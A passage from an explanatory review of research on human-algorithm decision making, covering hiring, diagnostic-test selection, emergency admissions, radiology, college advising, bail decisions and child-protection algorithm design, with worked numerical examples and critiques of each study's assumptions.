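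McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea on 1,083 people who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants could see how often applicants with each combination of job and type were good, and which types the algorithm recommended.

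One algorithm recommended hiring any type of which at least half were good. Another ignored the engineers when it calculated these shares, on the theory that people would hire engineers whatever it recommended. Two further algorithms stayed silent on types B and C. The table shows the recommendations and how often people hired good applicants or turned down bad ones:

| Algorithm | A | B and C | D | E | Correct decisions |
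|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Most accurate alone | No | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Ignores engineers | No | Hire | Hire | No | 81.6% |
| Sometimes silent | No | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Ignores engineers and sometimes silent | No | – | Hire | No | 80.1% |

The first two algorithms differ only on type E, but people's accuracy was more than five points higher with the one that ignores engineers, because they overrode its recommendations for engineers. Someone who followed every recommendation would do no better with this algorithm, since the other is by definition the most accurate. People departed from 26% of the recommendations of the algorithm that ignores engineers, compared with 20% for the most accurate one, so a manager who chose the algorithm people followed more often would have picked the worse one.

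An analyst who assumed ideal users would also have chosen a different algorithm. An ideal user would be right 96% of the time with the algorithm in the last row, more often than with any other algorithm in the experiment. Real people were right only 80.1% of the time with it, and did at least as well with the simpler algorithm that always gave a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess think people make less accurate decisions when an algorithm is more complicated.

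The researchers knew exactly how jobs, personality types and ability were related, and had guessed correctly that people would hire the engineers. A real employer doesn't know in advance how such things are related or whom people will hire. People's response to a recommendation can also depend on the whole set of rules behind it, so data on how they used one algorithm may not predict how they will use another. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on the mistakes people make without help, if people are more likely to follow advice where their own decisions are poor.

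### Users who misread information, and users who learn

Sometimes the designer chooses which facts people see instead of what to recommend. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), Noti, Donahue and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks diagnostic tests for a doctor to use. The true risk is a weighted sum of the test results, but the doctor has her own ideas about the weights. If test $i$ has a true weight of $a_i$ and she gives it a weight of $h_i$, her average squared error is

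$$\sum_{i\ \text{not used}}a_i^2+\sum_{i\ \text{used}}(a_i-h_i)^2$$

when the results are independent and on a common scale, and she is right about the average risk. A test therefore helps her only if $h_i$ has the right sign and is less than twice $a_i$. In their example there are three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Change in error if she uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.160 |
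| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.040 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.0075 |

An ideal doctor would use all three tests and make no error. This doctor's error is 0.14 with no tests, 0.2525 with all three, and 0.0925 with only tests 2 and 3. The algorithm should withhold test 1, the most informative, because she exaggerates its importance so much.

That advice changes if she learns. Suppose using a test once teaches her its true weight. With all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she never learns to read test 1. The full set therefore gives a lower total error only if she sees at least three patients.

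Teaching her test 1 loses 0.16 now and gains 0.09 for each later patient, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the designer cares about later patients. If each patient counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, teaching is worthwhile when $0.09\,\delta/(1-\delta)$ exceeds 0.16, or when $\delta$ is above 0.64. The same calculation applies if $1-\delta$ is the chance that she stops using the system after each patient. Noti and colleagues prove that more patience and faster learning both lead the algorithm to choose more informative tests.

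They also prove that some fixed set of tests, used from the beginning, is always at least as good as any changing sequence, so the algorithm never needs to start with easy tests and move on to harder ones. Part of the reason is that the doctor learns about a test only by using it. Waiting doesn't make test 1 any easier to learn, so if it is worth teaching, there is no reason to delay. The result might not hold if experience with one test made another easier to understand, which the model rules out.

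The model also assumes that experience always brings the doctor closer to the truth. This requires her to find out what happened to her patients, which isn't always possible. If she doesn't learn, the algorithm that insists on test 1 keeps making her decisions worse.

A designer could instead compensate for people's mistakes by changing the number they see. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found evidence that people can do better when an AI appears more confident than it is. The fact-checkers' weights show how this might work. To offset the extra weight they give their own evidence, a designer would have to show them 98.5% when the AI's real probability was 81%. The participant with two-to-one evidence for "false" would then correctly call the statement true.

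But the same display would mislead someone who weighs evidence properly. If she had ten-to-one evidence that the statement was false, she should put the probability that it's true at 30%, but the inflated figure of 98.5% would lead her to put it at 87%. Agarwal and colleagues add that the benefit may wear off as people learn that the AI's probabilities aren't calibrated. Anyone who keeps a record will notice that statements marked 98.5% are true only 81% of the time, and may discount the AI's probabilities even when they are calibrated.

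## Human knowledge and aims in deployed systems

In the fact-checking study, researchers could compare people's answers with a database, and they chose the rule for paying people. Researchers who study institutions seldom have either advantage. Doctors and college advisers work without a stated penalty for each mistake. Their actions also change the outcomes that researchers later record, and they learn things in conversation that never reach a dataset. Under these conditions, researchers can't calculate a rational benchmark, but they can still test whether people have relevant information that an algorithm lacks, and sometimes whether any plausible aims could explain people's decisions.

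### Testing for private information

Comparing accuracy doesn't settle whether people have private information. An expert who uses good information crudely may be less accurate than an algorithm that uses poorer information well. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, therefore look only at cases that have the same recorded inputs. Let $X$ be the algorithm's inputs, $\hat Y$ the person's prediction and $Y$ the outcome. If the person knows nothing useful beyond $X$, then

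$$Y\perp\hat Y\mid X$$

which means that among cases with the same inputs, the person's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human predictions.
3. Calculate the total error of the predictions after the swaps.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

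If the person has no private information, it shouldn't matter which of two identical cases got which prediction. The p-value is therefore roughly the share of shuffles that do as well as the real predictions.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome. An outcome was bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that uses nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin:

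| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than either rule, but they had information that the score didn't include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the total error in only 44. In those pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. They had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of the 44 pairs, when chance alone would give about 22.

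This result doesn't depend on a payoff function. In each of the 42 pairs, a swap would turn two correct decisions into one missed patient and one unnecessary admission, which is worse however one weighs the two mistakes. But the test doesn't measure how much the information is worth, and information the score leaves out may still be available to an algorithm. For example, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about but a hospital could also add to the algorithm.

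The outcome measure is also a problem. Suppose two identical patients would each receive an urgent procedure if admitted, and would each recover without it. If doctors admit one of them at random, the record shows a bad outcome for that patient and a good one for the other. The pair then counts as evidence of private information that the doctors didn't have. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting readmissions, and point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. Neither fully removes the problem, so some of the 42 pairs may be misleading.

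The test is also less trustworthy when the pairs aren't identical. With $L$ pairs and $K$ shuffles, Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm at significance level $\alpha$ is at most

$$\alpha+1-(1-\varepsilon)^L+\frac{1}{K+1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the right swapping probability is from one half in the worst-matched pair. It is zero for identical pairs. If it is 0.01, so that a fair coin stands in for a 51:49 one, the middle part of the bound already comes to 63% with 100 pairs. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

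### Cases that an algorithm can't tell apart

Two X-rays are never identical, so the pairing method doesn't suit them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with groups of cases that look alike to a whole class of models. A group $S$ qualifies if, for every model $f$ in the class,

$$|\text{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)|\le\alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is small, no model in the class can do much to separate the cases in the group by outcome. If a person's predictions still vary with the outcome inside the group, the person is adding information that the models don't provide.

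Within a group, a straight line fitted to the person's predictions has a squared error at least $4\,\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2-2\alpha$ lower than that of any model in the class. Every model has an error of at least $\text{Var}(Y)-2\alpha$, while the line has an error of $\text{Var}(Y)-\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2/\text{Var}(\hat Y)$. The bound follows because predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4.

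Alur and colleagues applied this to eight models from a public competition and 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists were about as good as the models overall at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight models predicted the condition for 148 patients (29.6%), so their predictions couldn't distinguish these patients from one another. The published rates imply that 106 had the condition and 42 didn't. The radiologists correctly cleared between 8 and 20 of the 42.

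Whether this helps depends on the payoffs. The radiologist with the clearest advantage called 18 of the 42 healthy patients healthy, but she also called 17 of the 106 ill patients healthy. She was right about 107 of the 148 patients, and the models were right about 106. The patients she called healthy still had a 49% chance of illness, and those she called ill had a 79% chance. Her opinion is therefore valuable for a treatment that is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above, say, 60%. It has no value for a treatment that is worthwhile above 20%, because every patient in the group should then get it.

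The radiologist saw the same X-rays as the models, so her advantage came from reading them differently, and a better model might learn to do the same. The models come from a 2021 comparison and are now old. The ground truth was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so some of her success may reflect habits that radiologists share.

In another test by Alur and colleagues, people looked at photographs of groups that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The researchers compared these guesses with every possible shallow decision tree built on 33 features of the photographs. The resulting model was right 72.2% of the time, and the best-trained people were right 67.3% of the time. But among photographs that the model scored alike, people's guesses still helped predict which groups had succeeded.

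### An advising trial at Georgia State University

Both methods treat human judgement as a prediction that does not affect the outcome. But a college adviser who suggests dropping a course is trying to change the student's grades. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, extend the 2023 test to such actions. They explicitly don't assume that advisers maximise utility, and ask only whether advisers use information that an algorithm lacks and whether this helps students.

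The data come from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, which began with the students who entered in 2016. Of 1,037 students, 520 got intensive advising supported by an algorithm that flagged students at risk, and 517 got the standard service. After four years, the first group had an average grade 0.16 points higher and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the trial to find significant benefits.

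The trial shows that the programme as a whole worked there, but it can't separate the effects of its parts. Each adviser in the programme had about 150 students, half the university's usual number, so students may have gained from the extra attention, the algorithm, the advisers' judgement or all three. To study the advisers' judgement, Schechtman and colleagues used the records of 5,269 meetings. Advisers ticked which of 20 kinds of intervention they made, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling, and wrote 1,888 comments.

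### What counts as an expert intervention

One student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, and the adviser planned a schedule with classrooms close together. To say when such an action shows expertise, Schechtman and colleagues give a causal definition. Let $A=1$ if the adviser takes the action, $Y=1$ if the student does well, and $U$ be a relevant fact that the algorithm can't see. The notation $do(A=1)$ means that someone sets the action from outside, as in an experiment. For a student with recorded features $x$ and hidden fact $u$, an action is *expertly targeted* if it meets three conditions:

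- It is effective, meaning that $P(Y=1\mid do(A=1),x,u)$ is higher than $P(Y=1\mid do(A=0),x,u)$.
- It is targeted, meaning that the hidden fact makes the adviser more likely to take the action.
- Its effect is heterogeneous, meaning that the action helps students with this hidden fact more than it helps otherwise similar students without it.

The advice about nearby classrooms meets the definition if it raises this student's chance of good grades, if the adviser gave it because of the condition, and if it would have helped other students less. Good advice given to everyone doesn't meet the definition.

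Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of data on features, actions and outcomes can establish expertise in this sense without further assumptions. Their proof constructs two different causal models that produce the same data. With a convenient choice of numbers, both give these results for 800 students with the same features:

| | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser acted | 500 | 100 |
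| Adviser didn't act | 0 | 200 |

In one model, 400 of the 800 students have a hidden need. Help always works for them and works half the time for the others. The adviser is an expert who helps every student with the need and a random half of the rest. In the other model, the adviser helps a random three quarters of the students, and help works for five in six recipients, regardless of who they are. Assigning help at random could distinguish the models, because it would work for 75% of recipients in the first and 83% in the second. The Georgia State trial randomly assigned students to the programme, but not to particular interventions.

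The data can show whether actions and outcomes are related among students with the same features. If advisers target the action expertly, the two will be related unless the effects of the action and of the hidden fact cancel exactly. But a relationship doesn't establish expert targeting, since it means only that the action changes some students' outcomes, that hidden facts influence some actions, or both. Advice given by coin toss would also produce a relationship if it worked, and so would harmful advice.

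The relationship can also be negative when advisers are doing well. If they give extra help to students with a family emergency, those students may still get lower grades than others. Schechtman and colleagues therefore tested each of the 20 interventions in both directions, for a total of 40 tests per outcome.

### The five interventions that passed

After removing students with missing data, they had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students who were similar at enrolment and swapped the advisers' actions instead of predictions. Five interventions passed, four for a grade average of at least 3.5 that term and one for staying enrolled the next term:

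| Intervention | Associated with | Corrected p-value | Count | Comments giving a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule an appointment | Lower grades | 0.040 | 1,035 | 157 |
| Discuss problems with progress | Lower grades | 0.050 | 666 | 27 |
| Correct the schedule | Lower grades | 0.050 | 503 | 36 |
| Develop a degree plan | Higher grades | 0.040 | 1,810 | 6 |
| Recommend a schedule | Staying enrolled | 0.040 | 1,601 | 243 |

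None of the interventions in a student's first year showed a significant relationship with results after four years.

Schechtman and colleagues corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among significant results below 5%. They applied it separately to each set of 40 tests, so it doesn't correct for the several outcomes and periods they tried.

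Some of the five passed very narrowly. The test used 1,000 random shuffles, but the appendix lists how many pairs would raise or lower the error if swapped, which is enough to calculate the p-values exactly. With the same correction and ties split evenly, the p-value is about 0.09 for recommending a schedule and 0.055 for correcting one, so neither passes. The p-values for the other three are about 0.04.

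The checks in the appendix also give less support than the text suggests. One adviser had kept poor records, and the text says that leaving out her students doesn't change the results, but without them the p-value for recommending a schedule is 0.16. The p-values for grades in that check match the main analysis to six decimal places for all 20 interventions. This is hardly possible with different students, so the table probably repeats the main results by mistake. Developing a degree plan passes at only one of the six cut-offs for good grades, 3.5. Discussing progress no longer passes when the analysis includes students whose transfer status is unknown. Only the advice to schedule an appointment passes every version of the test for grades.

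None of the pairs matched exactly, so the guarantee against false alarms is weak. The same students also appear in several semesters, and the test treats these as separate observations. If some students consistently get good grades and some consistently get certain advice, treating their semesters as separate makes chance relationships look more significant than they are.

The largest problem is that the test defines the algorithm's information too narrowly. Schechtman and colleagues didn't have the risk scores that the advisers saw, so they used only facts from enrolment, such as age, high-school grades and test scores, and left out grades earned in college. If an adviser warns a student about her progress because she failed two courses last term, the test counts this as using "non-algorithmic" information, though any early-warning system could use the same grades.

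### How far to trust "two in three"

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly expert. They count every intervention of the five kinds that passed, which gives 5,615 of 8,385, or 67%. They say that passing is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. The count can therefore include interventions that were not expert, since if a kind passes because of a few well-judged interventions, all the others of that kind count too.

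The figure also depends heavily on which categories pass. It falls to 42% without the two that fail the exact calculation, and to 12% with only the advice to schedule an appointment. The real share could be higher or lower than any of these, because the test has little power to detect rare interventions, which advisers may also have used expertly.

The comments are better evidence that advisers used information from conversations. One student felt uncomfortable in a maths course, and her adviser agreed she could withdraw and take it in the summer. Another wanted a break from maths but needed the credits to stay on track, and her adviser urged her to take the course. An algorithm that recorded only that both students wanted to put off maths could not have distinguished the two cases.

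The comments give much better evidence for some interventions than for others. Developing a degree plan was the most common of the five interventions, but only six comments explain why an adviser did it. When advisers gave a reason for recommending a schedule, it was always that the student had asked. Students who ask about next term's courses probably intend to return, so recommending a schedule could be linked to staying enrolled even if advisers used no expertise. Advisers tailored the schedule to the student in at least 81 cases, but the test records only whether they recommended one.

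The usual reason for scheduling an appointment was that the student had missed one or hadn't made one. This probably identifies students in difficulty, and it fits the idea that advisers were helping students at risk and not harming them. But a booking system could supply the same information, so the strongest statistical result concerns the kind of knowledge that would be easiest to give to an algorithm.

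### When an apparent error reflects a different aim

Staying enrolled isn't always best for a student. Some left Georgia State for a college that suited them better, and an adviser who helped them transfer would look unsuccessful in the data.

The emergency doctors are a clearer example. They were right much less often than the rule of admitting patients with a score above 7. But for every 1,000 patients, the doctors sent home about 4 who went on to have a bad outcome, and the rule would have sent home about 113. The doctors also admitted about 350 more patients unnecessarily than the rule would have. If a missed patient is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the doctors' policy is better.

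An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can ask whether any payoffs would justify the decisions. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when the data can show that none would. His main example is a judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judge wants to avoid releasing someone who then fails to appear in court, and to avoid detaining someone who would have appeared. She may weigh these two outcomes in any way, and may have learned anything in the courtroom. She makes a *systematic prediction mistake* if no combination of weights and private information could make her choices optimal, given accurate beliefs about how risk varies with defendants' recorded characteristics.

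Rambachan proves that two further assumptions are necessary to detect such mistakes. The analyst must assume that some characteristics affect only the judge's beliefs about risk, not how she weighs the costs. Otherwise, a judge who seems too strict with some group may care more about failures to appear in that group. The analyst also needs a limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, which nobody observes. Without one, the analyst can't rule out that the judge knew everyone she detained would fail to appear.

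Differences between judges can provide that limit if courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants with no record, and 6 of them fail to appear. A lenient judge with similar cases releases 90, and 9 fail to appear. Even if all 10 people the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, the total would be 19 in 100. So at most 13 of the 40 people the strict judge detained, or 32.5%, would have failed to appear.

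Suppose also that she releases half of the defendants with long records, and 40% of those fail to appear. She could detain some of these people and release the same number of those she detained with no record, and there would be fewer failures. No weighing of the two costs can justify her choices unless it depends on a defendant's record. In general, let $x_0$ be the characteristics that may affect the judge's costs and $x_1$ the others. Let $\mu_1$ be the failure rate among released defendants and $\bar\mu_0$ the highest possible rate among detained ones. Her choices can be optimal only if, for every $x_0$,

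$$\max_{x_1}\mu_1(x_0,x_1)\le\min_{x_1}\bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1)$$

where each side covers only the groups in which she released or detained someone.

Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City from 2008 to 2013, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. These judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. In simulations, replacing them with an algorithm only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk never lowered his measure of social welfare, and raised it by up to 20%. Replacing them for all defendants could lower welfare by up to 25%, depending on how one weighs detention against failures to appear. The abstract of the published version, Rambachan (2024), still reports the 20% estimate and the benefit of replacing judges only where they make mistakes.

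The 20% is a lower bound, because a judge with wrong beliefs can still pass the test. But it depends on what the analyst assumes judges care about. A judge who avoids detaining parents of young children may wrongly appear to misjudge risk if the analyst assumes that family circumstances affect only risk. Rambachan suggests repeating the test with different assumptions about which characteristics affect the judge's payoff. This serves the same purpose as checking a comparison of signals across many payoff functions.

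### When better information makes the outcome worse

If an institution and its staff have different aims, more informative advice can hurt the institution even when everyone reasons perfectly. Xu's (2024) *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* models an institution that designs an algorithm, sees its prediction, and then either decides the case itself or passes it to an employee who has private information. The paper's opening example is a child protection agency whose social workers investigate too rarely because they find investigations burdensome.

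Suppose the agency loses 7 points for each case of maltreatment it misses and 3 for each unnecessary investigation. It therefore wants to investigate when the chance of maltreatment is above 30%. The social worker investigates only when he thinks the chance is at least 50%. Xu calls the range between 30% and 50% the *disagreement interval*. She proves that the agency gains by passing him a case only if his information could move the probability to either side of this interval. He might then choose either action, and the agency would agree with him whichever he chose.

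Now let 300 of every 1,000 reports involve maltreatment, and let the worker's own impression of a case be right 80% of the time, whether or not there is maltreatment. The algorithm can identify 200 reports with a 90% chance of maltreatment, which leaves 800 with a 15% chance. The agency's losses are:

| What the algorithm reveals | Worker investigates from 50% | Worker shares the agency's 30% |
|---|---|---|
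| Nothing | 840 | 840 |
| Everything it can | 900 | 636 |
| A blurred version | 694 | 694 |

Without the algorithm, the worker investigates whenever his impression is alarming. If he learns from the algorithm that a report has only a 15% chance of involving maltreatment, an alarming impression raises that chance to 41%. The agency would want to investigate at 41%, but he doesn't, so he misses all 120 cases of maltreatment in the low-risk group. The agency can't solve this by deciding these cases itself, because without his impression, its best choice is also to investigate none of them.

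The blurred version moves 57 randomly chosen high-risk reports into the low-risk group, which raises the chance of maltreatment in that group to 20%. An alarming impression then raises it to exactly 50%, just enough for him to investigate. Xu shows that when full disclosure isn't best, the best algorithm is usually like this one, as informative as possible in one direction and less informative than it could be in the other.

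A better-informed worker can also do harm if the agency must let him decide. Suppose the algorithm puts the chance at 60% for a case. A worker with no information of his own investigates, and the agency loses 1.2 points on average. If the worker's enquiries move the chance to 45% or 75%, equally often, he drops the cases at 45%, and the average loss rises to 1.95. If he has much better information, which moves the chance to 20% or 100%, the average loss falls to 0.7. An agency that can choose who decides never loses from having a better-informed worker, because it can decide the case itself.

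Xu concludes that rules requiring a human decision-maker or the most accurate possible algorithm can make decisions worse. She reads the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, as requiring that every decision be passed to a person. That reading is stricter than the wording she quotes, since someone can oversee a system without deciding every case.

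Blurring the algorithm is also risky in practice, because the agency would have to know the worker's threshold and how good his information is. Xu assumes the agency knows both, but Rambachan's results suggest they would be hard to learn from records of decisions. The model also measures every outcome by the agency's payoffs. A worker who investigates less may be lazy, or he may weigh the harm of investigating an innocent family more heavily than the agency does. If the problem is his workload, reducing it until he is willing to investigate at 41% would lower the agency's loss to 636 without hiding anything from him.
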